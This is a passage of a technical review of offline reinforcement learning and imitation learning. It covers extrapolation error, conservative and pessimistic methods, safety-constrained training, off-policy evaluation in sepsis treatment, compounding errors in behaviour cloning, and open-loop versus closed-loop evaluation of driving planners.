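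Measuring the error in the values themselves requires a task whose true values are known. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) used a simulated combination lock, a row of situations in which one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. Their data covered both actions evenly in every situation, so no action was unseen. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it bootstraps. The two had similar training errors (the gaps between estimates and targets), but ordinary Q-learning's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal.

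Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show why the training error can mislead. Along a fixed path with a known end, the value error at the start is exactly the sum of the one-step errors on the way. If those errors are random and largely unrelated, the typical value error is

√(H × L),

where L is the training loss, the average squared one-step error. A loss of 0.01 looks small, but over 10,000 steps it gives a typical value error of 10. If the one-step errors all had the same sign, the total could reach 1,000.

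When Xu and colleagues lengthened the lock from 512 to 4,096 situations, the value error of ordinary Q-learning rose about a thousandfold. If the one-step errors had stayed the same size, a path eight times as long could have accumulated at most eight times as much error, so the one-step errors must have grown too.

The lock data covered every action, so this error is separate from extrapolation error, and an online learner that bootstraps can suffer from it too. The error is harder to detect in offline learning because the developer usually doesn't know the true values and the policy can't test its long-range estimates by acting.

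### Would a more capable system make smaller errors?

A more capable system could make smaller extrapolation errors because it generalises better. A network that had learned how houses lose heat might correctly guess that "off" is dangerous on a freezing night without ever having seen an example. Some experiments support this. Ostrovski and colleagues found that wider networks narrowed the gap between passive and active agents on simple control tasks. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* describes offline Q-learning with up to 80 million parameters, in which a single policy learned 40 Atari games and reached human-level scores, even from mediocre data.

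Other results suggest the opposite. In Ostrovski and colleagues' tests, deeper networks widened the gap, and so did giving the passive agent more updates on the same data. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave a value network a richer description of each situation and action. Its performance improved overall, but the larger input made its value estimates less stable. The learning was online, so feedback eventually corrected the errors. Park and colleagues trained offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, and tried networks of up to 591 million parameters. None of the four standard methods solved all four of their hard robotics tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest. However, the team had deliberately ensured that the data had good coverage, so this is evidence about long tasks rather than unseen actions.

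A more capable system may also search harder for the action with the highest estimated value, which can make it overestimate that action more. Suppose all the actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 1.5 on average with 10 actions and by about 3.2 with 1,000. A system that considers 1,000 actions instead of 10 must therefore cut its typical error by more than half to avoid becoming more overoptimistic.

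The experiments used much smaller networks in games and simulated robots, so we can only infer how their results apply to today's most capable AI agents. Broad knowledge probably makes an agent's guesses about unfamiliar actions much better on average. But an agent that can write and run programs has an enormous number of possible actions, and a thorough search will tend to find the ones whose value it most overestimates. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how closely the situation resembles the training data and how hard the agent optimises.

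Live interaction is still needed even with better algorithms. Xu and colleagues' method decides at each recorded step whether to rely on the log or on the network's own estimate. After a million offline training steps, it succeeded in 40% of attempts on average across six groups of simulated robot tasks. After another million steps with interaction, it succeeded in 74%, though some of that gain may come from longer training. The success rate changed little in a task group where offline learning had already reached 93%, but it rose from 1% to 87% in a giant maze.

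## Keeping a policy close to its data, and testing it without running it

Without live trials to correct overestimates of an action's value, the developer has to keep those errors from influencing the policy. Most methods do this by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, but they differ in where they apply this constraint.

### Three ways to handle unseen actions

Fujimoto and colleagues, who named extrapolation error, proposed restricting the choice itself. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the Q-learning update but takes the maximum only over recorded actions:

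Q(s,a) ← r + γ max Q(s′,a′), for a′ such that (s′,a′) is in the dataset.

This restriction kept the estimate for "stay" correct in the "stay or jump" example. If the same action always has the same result and the log consists of unbroken episodes, the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every recorded situation. The guarantee fails when results are partly random, because a few lucky records can still mislead the learner.

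A robot arm rarely repeats a movement exactly, so the practical version also allows actions similar to the recorded ones. One network generates n actions that resemble the dataset's actions in similar situations. A second network adjusts each action by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0 this is roughly behaviour cloning, and with large n and Φ it approaches ordinary Q-learning. In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this demonstrator. It also matched or beat the behaviour policy in the Hopper experiments where ordinary methods had failed.

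Conservative Q-learning leaves every action available but lowers the estimates of those that the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the network to minimise

α ( E[Q(s,a) for a from μ] − E[Q(s,a) for a from the data] ) + ½ E[(Q(s,a) − target)²].

The last term is the usual training error. The part in brackets pushes down the values of actions drawn from μ, a distribution that favours whatever the network currently rates highly, and pushes up the values of recorded actions. The number α sets the strength. If each value could move separately, the result for one update would be

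Q(s,a) = target − α ( μ(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 ),

where β(a|s) is how often the behaviour policy took that action. Suppose the household turned the boiler off on one freezing night in a hundred, μ picks "off" half the time and α is 0.1. The estimate for "off" drops by 4.9, while the estimate for "on" rises by about 0.05.

Some individual values can therefore end up too high, but Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated average value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in any recorded situation. For simplicity, the proof assumes that each action appears at least occasionally in each of those situations, so it covers rare actions better than absent ones. On many benchmark tasks, the method earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods.

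The third approach is to train without ever asking for the value of an unseen action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a separate estimate V(s) of how good a situation is. They fit it to the recorded actions by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The factor in front equals τ when the action is better than V(s) and 1 − τ when it is worse. If τ is above one half, errors on better actions count more than errors on worse ones, so V(s) moves towards the values of the better actions. For two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, τ = 0.5 gives the plain average of 5, τ = 0.7 gives 7 and τ = 0.9 gives 9. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action. The target for Q is r + γV(s′), which involves no unseen action. Finally, the policy learns to copy the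 dataset's actions, giving more weight to those whose Q exceeds V. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that offline learning can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions.

The copying step is sensitive to errors in an action's estimated advantage, because the weights usually grow exponentially with that estimate. An error that inflates the estimate by three units on the method's scale gives the action about twenty times the weight it should have. Developers often cap the weights, but then all actions that reach the cap get the same weight, even if some are better than others.

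All three methods control which actions the policy prefers in situations like those in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues point out that the policy may still encounter different situations once it is running.

### What pessimism guarantees

These methods are forms of pessimism, which treats poorly covered actions as bad until data show otherwise. The version with the clearest guarantee subtracts an explicit penalty. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use the update

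Q(s,a) = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(s,a),

where Γ(s,a) is large if the data say little about the action. In simple problems it shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Online learners often use the same formula with a plus sign, to encourage themselves to try uncertain actions.

Suppose the penalty is 10/√n, where n is the number of records for an action. Action A has 10,000 records with an average reward of 5, and action B has four records with an average of 8. After the penalty, A is worth 4.9 and B is worth 3, so the pessimistic learner chooses A. An online learner that added the same amount instead of subtracting it would value them at 5.1 and 13, so it would try B and learn more about its value. If B is worth 8, the pessimistic learner loses 3 every time it chooses A and never finds out. The overview *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*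 (2026) notes this drawback: the policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value of those regions is high.

A short argument shows what the developer gets in return. Assume that every estimate is within Γ of the truth, and compare the action the pessimist chooses with the best one:

true(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − Γ(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) − Γ(best) ≥ true(best) − 2Γ(best).

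The middle step holds because the pessimistic method picks the action with the highest penalised estimate. So the loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the best action, however little data there is on the others. Without the penalty, a single badly estimated action could lead to a bad choice.

The same idea extends to long tasks. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimism reduces the requirement from covering all policies to covering one. The learner can then compete with any policy that the data cover well. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, analyse a basic version for tasks with H steps and a finite number of situations. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

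H × Σ d*(s,a) / √( n × d(s,a) ),

where n is the number of recorded episodes, and d* and d are how often the best policy and the behaviour policy reach a situation and action at each step. The sum runs over everything the best policy does. Four times as much data halves the shortfall. If the behaviour policy took a necessary action a hundredth as often, that action's term would be ten times as large, and if it never took the action, this bound would not apply.

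The guarantee is relative to the data. A controller trained on a log in which every household bursts its pipes may come close to the best of those households and still burst pipes. Good coverage also doesn't show that an action is safe, since a log can contain many examples of reckless driving. And the argument depends on Γ being large enough. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which applies pessimism to sequences of medical treatments, shows that performance depends heavily on the constant that scales the penalty. If the constant is too small, the guarantee fails where coverage is thin, and if it is too large, the method over-penalises treatments that the data cover well. A developer who can't run the policy has no direct way to check whether the constant is too small or too large.

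Ni and colleagues see a further problem if the system will keep learning after release. If offline training gave an action almost no probability, that action may be hard to recover later, even when a few live trials would show it was right. Pessimism suits a policy with frozen weights better than one that someone intends to improve.

### When the data outweigh the stated goal

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained offline on wrong rewards often perform well. In their main example, the one-legged Hopper robot has to move forward quickly without falling. They kept the recorded movements but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. Policies trained on these labels often did much better than both the behaviour policy and a clone of it, and in some cases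 they beat policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although nothing in the false rewards favoured staying up.

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms and traced the effect to two causes acting together. One is pessimism. An algorithm that assigns low value to whatever lies outside the data will favour policies that stay inside it, for the whole episode and not only at the next step. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct, and they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving

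maximise the given reward, subject to never leaving the data.

The other cause is how people collect data. A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are the good ones. A small grid world shows how these two causes combine. An agent has to reach a key and avoid lava, and every recording in which it touches the lava ends early. The pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst possible outcome for the missing part of a short recording, so it avoids the lava and heads for the key under all three false rewards. A policy trained to imitate the same data fails because it also copies the moves that led to the lava.

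Without the second cause, the effect largely disappears. In the HalfCheetah task, all the recordings have the same length, and policies trained on false rewards at best did about as well as imitation in most cases. Datasets from a mixture of policies also weakened the effect, because a policy can stay close to such data in many ways, some of them poor. Diverse data can therefore hurt when the reward is unreliable, although it helps a learner find better actions when the reward is good. The effect also depended on the algorithm, and conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with false rewards on one robot's datasets.

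This is a safety advantage over online learning, where a wrong reward directly shapes what the system seeks out. Li and colleagues prove that if the data contain only safe situations, and some policy can stay among them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data will rarely leave them, whatever its reward. To test this, they deleted every step with a safety cost from a benchmark's datasets and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These performed comparably to the best specialised methods, except in one family of tasks that was also difficult for other methods.

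The drawback is that the developer loses some control. If reversing the reward hardly changes what the policy does, correcting a faulty reward may hardly change it either. Li and colleagues warn that the bias in the data can also conflict with the user's intention, in which case even the right reward would lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose the household's meter shares a power supply with the boiler and often stops recording when the boiler is off, so the longest recordings come from nights of continuous heating. A strongly pessimistic controller may then keep the boiler on all night, even if its reward includes the price of gas.

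The finding also means that a high benchmark score may come from how the recordings were cut rather than from anything the algorithm learned about the goal. Li and colleagues suggest training each algorithm on false rewards as a control, which takes only computing time.

### Safety guarantees published in 2026

Deleting unsafe steps requires knowing which steps are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, work with weaker information. Their method needs comparisons of two short clips, with a label for the safer one, and 200 yes-or-no judgements about whether a whole recording exceeded its safety budget. It proceeds as follows:

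1. A network learns a safety score for each situation from the comparisons.
2. Each recording gets the average score of its situations.
3. A statistical test uses the 200 judgements to decide how far down the ranking the selection may go.
4. A new policy clones the selected recordings.

The test starts with the top 15% of recordings, which will contain about 30 of the 200 judged ones. It can certify that at most a quarter of this selection is unsafe only if no more than about four of those 30 are unsafe. If the selection passes, the test moves on to a slightly larger one, and it stops at the first failure. If even the top 15% fails, the method returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

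With the standard settings, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe. This does not mean that 90% of its certificates are right. For one simulated robot, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated trials, and every certificate was wrong.

The certificate describes the training set and doesn't guarantee how the policy will behave. On 15 tasks from DSRL, a standard benchmark of simulated robots with safety costs, the cloned policies kept their average cost within budget on 12, and the method issued certificates on four. The frozen procedure also stayed within budget on all five tasks of a second suite. In one failure, on a simulated swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, but the clone's cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Policies cloned only from recordings within budget still exceeded it on three of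 20 tasks. Many individual episodes can also go over budget even when the average is within it. When Haroon and Fleming ran the policies, they estimated a 22.4% chance of an episode going over budget, compared with 62.7% for clones of all the data. The safety comparisons used the benchmark's cost function, so they don't show how well the method works with human judges.

FOCAL, another method for safe offline learning, tries to recognise danger in each situation (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*). It classes a situation as feasible if some policy could avoid every violation from there on. One network estimates feasibility from the data, and another estimates reward by implicit Q-learning. Training pushes the policy towards reward in feasible situations and towards smaller violations in infeasible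 ones, while keeping it close to the recorded actions. In use, the policy generates several candidate actions (16 in one set of tests), discards those the first network rates as unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it takes the one rated least dangerous.

FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 DSRL tasks, which cover robots and simulated driving. Each result averages three training runs with 20 episodes per run. On one navigation task the average cost was 0.65 of the limit, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 1.10. That spread is only possible if at least one run exceeded the limit, so "safe on every task" is true of the averages but not of every trained policy.

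Keswani and colleagues state that FOCAL gives no guarantee for each situation at deployment. Their mathematical bounds apply to the policy's target actions in training, not to the actions it produces in use, and the danger network accepts some unsafe actions. FOCAL also needs enough data near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where careful operators tend to leave few records. Certified curation also lacks a guarantee that holds in every state after release. For both methods, the researchers measured the policies' true costs by running the policies in a simulator.

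### Estimating a policy's performance from another policy's records

Without a simulator, a developer can turn to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under another. The most direct method is importance weighting. It counts a record more heavily if the new policy would have been likelier to produce it. For a record i with actions a₁ to a_T, the weight is

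wᵢ = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ),

the product over all steps of the new policy's probability for each action divided by the behaviour policy's. The estimated performance is the average of wᵢ × Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the total reward in the record.

Reweighting the log works well for a single decision. Suppose the household left the boiler on 80% of the time and off 20%, and the new controller would leave it on 40% of the time and off 60%. Each "on" record gets a weight of 0.5 (40/80) and each "off" record a weight of 3 (60/20). The weighted log then resembles one that the controller might have produced.

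The product becomes unmanageable on long tasks. Suppose the new policy always takes one definite action and the logged policy matches it with probability 1/2 at each step. A record with even one mismatch gets a weight of zero, so after 20 steps only about one record in a million has a nonzero weight.

| Decisions per record | Matching records per million, if each step matches with probability 1/2 | If each step matches with probability 0.9 |
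|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 590,490 |
| 10 | 977 | 348,678 |
| 20 | 1 | 121,577 |

The one match gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. The estimate would still be right on average over many datasets, but the developer has only one. With a million records, there is a 39% chance that none matches, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise, the estimate depends on one or a few nights. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This prevents absurdly large values, but with one match the estimate is just that night's result.

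The right-hand column shows why staying close to the data helps with testing as well as training. The more often a new policy departs from the logged one, the fewer records can be used to test it. But a policy that seldom departs from the logged one has less room to improve on it.

Other problems remain even with short records. If the behaviour policy never took an action, weighting can't supply the missing result. Fujimoto and colleagues add that the method needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities and works poorly when actions have many dimensions. Doctors don't log these probabilities as a computer program can, so an evaluator has to estimate them from the same records. The method also depends on the world responding to the new policy as it did to the old one, which can fail once people adapt to a system.

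An evaluator can avoid the long product by training a network to estimate the new policy's value, but this brings back extrapolation error. A conservative estimate reduces the risk of overrating the policy, but sometimes leads the evaluator to reject a good one. Checking every possible policy is harder still. Yin and Wang note that it requires data covering everything any policy might do, whereas learning one good policy does not.

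### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about doses. Hospitals keep detailed records of these treatments, which makes sepsis a natural test case for offline learning.

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in Nature Medicine. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and doses into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours and a reward for survival. The program learned from one database of American intensive care records, and the researchers used importance weighting to test it on another. They estimated that its policy was better than the doctors', and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

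In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues, including several of the AI Clinician's developers, published guidelines in the same journal that set out the difficulties with such evaluations. One difficulty is that few records may be usable. Three days of treatment contain 18 decisions, one every four hours. If agreement at each step were independent, even a policy that agreed with the doctors 64% of the time would match a patient's complete record only about once in 3,000. A database of tens of thousands of patients could then yield only a few dozen usable records or fewer.

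Missing information is harder to correct for. Doctors see things that aren't in the database, and they give more drugs to patients who look worse. Those patients also die more often. If a program recommends moderate doses, the patients whose treatment matched its recommendation may have survived because they were less ill. Importance weights can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for what a doctor noticed and didn't record.

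In 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues reported another external test in the medical journal JAMA, this time of a program that recommends when to start vasopressin, one particular vasopressor. They trained it on about 3,600 patients and tested it on the records of about 10,200 others. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions had matched the program's recommendations. Narrowing the task to one drug makes such matches much more common. But the program would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The test was also retrospective, so unrecorded differences between patients could still explain part of the result.

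More recent algorithms have not removed the problem. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds a penalty to implicit Q-learning that grows with an action's distance from the nearest recorded actions. In robot simulations, where the policy can be run, this raised the average Hopper score from 80 to 99 and made results more consistent. For sepsis, Wanjari had only records from the database used to train the AI Clinician. The new policy agreed with doctors less often overall than ordinary implicit Q-learning did (64% against 69%), but more often near the end of a record (86% against 75%).

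Agreement near the end counts as success whether the patient was discharged or died, so it measures how closely the program matches doctors, not whether patients benefit. Wanjari's other main measure is the value the program assigns to its own choices minus the value it assigns to the doctors'. It rose from slightly below zero to slightly above. But both values come from the same estimates that guided the program's choices, so the measure is not an independent check. In the "stay or jump" example, after eight updates, the faulty network would rate its own choice 2.1 points above the recorded one, when the recorded choice is actually 20 points better.

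A prospective trial could answer questions that can't be settled from the records. It would give recommendations to some doctors and not others, then compare how their patients fare. This would involve live interaction, and a doctor could refuse any recommended dose.

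## How small copying errors grow once a system acts

Behaviour cloning avoids the overvaluation problem, because a program that only copies doctors never has to estimate the value of a dose nobody gave. The remaining errors are ordinary mistakes in predicting what a doctor would do, and a developer can measure them on demonstrations held back from training.

But that measurement covers only situations the expert got into. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. It steers slightly wrong, and the car drifts towards the kerb. The recordings rarely show a car that close to the kerb or how to get back, so the program's next steering decision is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced it to a broken assumption. Standard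 supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same source as the training cases, but here the program's own actions determine what it encounters next.

### From T²ε to Tε

Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average rate at which the copy disagrees with the expert in the expert's own situations. Ross and Bagnell proved that

cost(copy) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε.

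With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can average as much as 10. This happens when all the errors fall on the first step, because an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of an error at the start and none afterwards. If the copy never recovers from that error, the extra cost is 100, so the average is 10. If equally irreversible errors are spread evenly over the task, the average is about 4.9. If each error affects only the step on which it happens, the average is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

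Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to get closer to the lower figure. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a policy learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The policy performs the task itself, sometimes with the expert choosing part of the actions.
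3. For every situation that came up, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it and returns to step 2.

The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches and u is the most one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If u is 1, the bound is 0.1. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u is 100 and the bound is back at 10. Corrections therefore help much more with recoverable errors, such as drifting in a lane, than with irreversible ones, such as driving off a cliff. This ε may also differ from the error rate in the expert's situations, since the policy's own situations can be harder.

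DAgger is online learning because the unfinished policy has to act during training. Ross and colleagues tried it in two video games, where crashes harm nobody. Using it on a real road would require a safety driver. Cloning from a fixed record keeps the unfinished policy off the road, but any drift towards the kerb then first appears after release.

### When demonstrations are enough

The quadratic bound was a major reason to prefer interactive methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap between behaviour cloning and interactive methods is often smaller than the bound suggested. They fixed the number of demonstrations, n, instead of the error rate. Their learner minimises the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's actions low probability. The total loss over an episode measures how probable the policy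 makes the whole demonstration, so a policy that fits well rarely departs from the expert at any point in an episode.

If the copy departs from the expert in one episode in 1,000, the average extra cost is at most 0.1 when T is 100 and 0.2 when T is 200. It grows linearly even if every departure is a disaster. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most about

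T × log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The older analysis had T² in place of T. It combined two worst cases: the highest error rate that n demonstrations allow, and errors scattered so widely that each one spoils a different episode. With the log loss, these can't both happen.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interactive learning can't improve on this without further assumptions about the available policies. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they scaled rewards to remove the effect of task length and found that longer tasks did not widen the gap between the copy and the expert.

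Their linear bound assumes, among other things, that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found that offline imitation matched the expert when this assumption held. They also proved that when it fails, offline imitation can hit a limit even in a one-step task, where errors cannot compound.

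The same rule must also apply at every step. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic growth in error returns. It can also return if the expert acts partly at random, unless deviations are easy to recover from. The demonstrations must also show what the expert really does. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that sees only a corrupted version of the expert's policy. The difficulty of offline imitation then grows exponentially with the length of the task, while interactive imitation avoids this exponential growth.

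Foster and colleagues measure data in whole demonstrations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts individual labelled situations, and finds that interactive learning needs significantly fewer of them when the expert can easily recover from mistakes.

### Why continuous actions are harder

Foster and colleagues' bound requires the copy to match the expert exactly most of the time. A copy of the household can do this because it only chooses between "on" and "off", but exact matching isn't feasible for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. If a driver steers 2.30 degrees, the copy may steer 2.31, and it will be slightly off like this at almost every step.

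Tiny errors do little harm if the system damps them. If a policy adds an error of 0.001 at every step and the existing error shrinks by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 0.01. But if errors grow by 10% per step, a single error of 0.001 becomes about 13.8 after 100 steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) mainly studies systems in which disturbances die out quickly, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. It proves that for some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations will have a larger error when it acts than the best achievable error on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, T.

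The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert would destabilise the other's system, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify the learner's system. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. A policy that copies closely enough to score well on the demonstrations will destabilise one of them. The result holds for any learning algorithm that produces this kind of policy, including conservative and implicit Q-learning. In a simulation of one such system, taking random actions or none at all gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

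When the system is stable, some methods can avoid this growth in errors. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. More complex policies can also avoid the bound, for instance by action chunking, which means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a setting where errors can grow as 2ᵀ if the policy sees only the current situation. With chunks of k actions that fit the expert well, the bound falls to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 20 and k = 10, that is 121 instead of about a million. However, a car using this method can't respond to a child stepping into the road until it finishes the current chunk.

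Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable, exponential growth in errors can be unavoidable for any method that has only demonstrations. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot showed no such growth even though its actions were continuous. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured whether errors grew or shrank in individual situations. Where the direction was clear, errors commonly grew, and clearly stable situations were uncommon. It concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly instead of expecting it to emerge from standard imitation.

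| Result | What the learner has | Extra cost as the task gets longer | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Demonstrations, copied with error rate ε | Up to T²ε | None about recovery |
| Ross and colleagues | Expert corrections in its own situations | Up to uTε | Small u, meaning the expert can recover cheaply |
| Foster and colleagues | n demonstrations | Linear in T | An expert the learner can represent, deterministic actions, one rule for all steps, log loss |
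| Simchowitz and colleagues | Demonstrations | Exponential in the worst case | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, a smooth and simple policy, narrow data |

### Learning the wrong cue

Suppose the heating controller can also read whether the boiler is on. The household uses the switch four times a day, and the log has an entry every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. A controller that repeats the current setting will match the household in 92 of 96 entries, or 96%, without using the thermometer. It gets wrong only the four entries where the household made a change. But if someone installs it while the boiler is off, it will never turn the boiler on.

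This is an example of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the problem, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of it. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) that confused policies have low error on recorded data but perform poorly in use.

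Interaction can expose the false cue. If the controller left the boiler off on a freezing night, the household's correction would be "on", which contradicts the rule of repeating the current setting. The 2019 paper's method trains policies for many possible sets of causes, then uses targeted interaction with the environment to choose between them. The copycat paper's method needs no interaction, but its designers already knew which cue to suppress. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators were looking. An offline developer can therefore reduce causal confusion, but usually needs information beyond the recorded actions.

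### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Experts often know things that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can cause errors in a sequence model, which predicts each item from everything before it, including its own earlier outputs.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and chooses that box in every recorded game. A model trained on these games correctly learns that the expert's chosen box always contains the prize. But when the model has to choose, it picks at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. It makes this error because it treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's informed choice was.

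A longer example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were (25% against 75%). But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six (60% against 10%). The combined effect is 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

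In one of three sample runs, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. It also settled on a wrong machine in another run. When the researchers let only the results count as evidence, the model tried several machines and moved towards the best one in all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues explain that this error persists however much data there is and however expressive the model, because the record leaves out what the expert knew. Their remedy, which resembles DAgger, is to have an expert with that knowledge supply the right action after each of the model's own choices. They describe learning to avoid the error from demonstrations alone as an open problem. The error can be negligible when the model's observations reveal what the expert knew. The same problem applies in principle to language models, because each word they write becomes part of the text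 they use to predict the next.

### Recorded drives and simulated drives

Self-driving research is a good test of how well error on recorded data predicts performance once a system acts, because researchers score the same systems in two ways. An open-loop test compares the path a system plans with what a human driver did on a recorded drive. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator and has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

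Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared the two on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Kind | Recorded drives | Simulated driving, with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-written rules | 38 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
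| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |

The planners that best predicted the human's path drove the worst. In one scene, the planner PDM-Open extrapolated its own small errors and left the road. A simpler version, which wasn't given the planned route, showed something resembling the copycat problem. When the researchers added two seconds of past motion to its inputs, its score on recorded driving rose from 69 to 72, but its score in simulation fell from 51 to 38.

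Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring, because a car that safely takes a different lane from the human loses points on the recorded test. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, adds that the rule-based planner may have had an unfair advantage because similar rules controlled the surrounding traffic. That can't explain the whole result, because the rule-based planner still scored 76, compared with 50 for PDM-Open, when the other cars replayed their recorded paths.

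Newer tests on recorded data better predict how systems drive in simulation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results and again found that distance from the human's path did not predict driving scores across seven systems. But a newer score based on factors such as collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress ranked eight systems almost as a simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception, SafeDrive, came third on the recorded test but fifth in simulation, despite having the best safety ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly.

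Within one family of models, error on recorded data can also be a good guide to how well a model drives in simulation. In Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), more training computation reduced both this error and simulated failures. The paper's definition of failure included making much more or much less progress than the human driver, which probably makes the two measures agree more closely.

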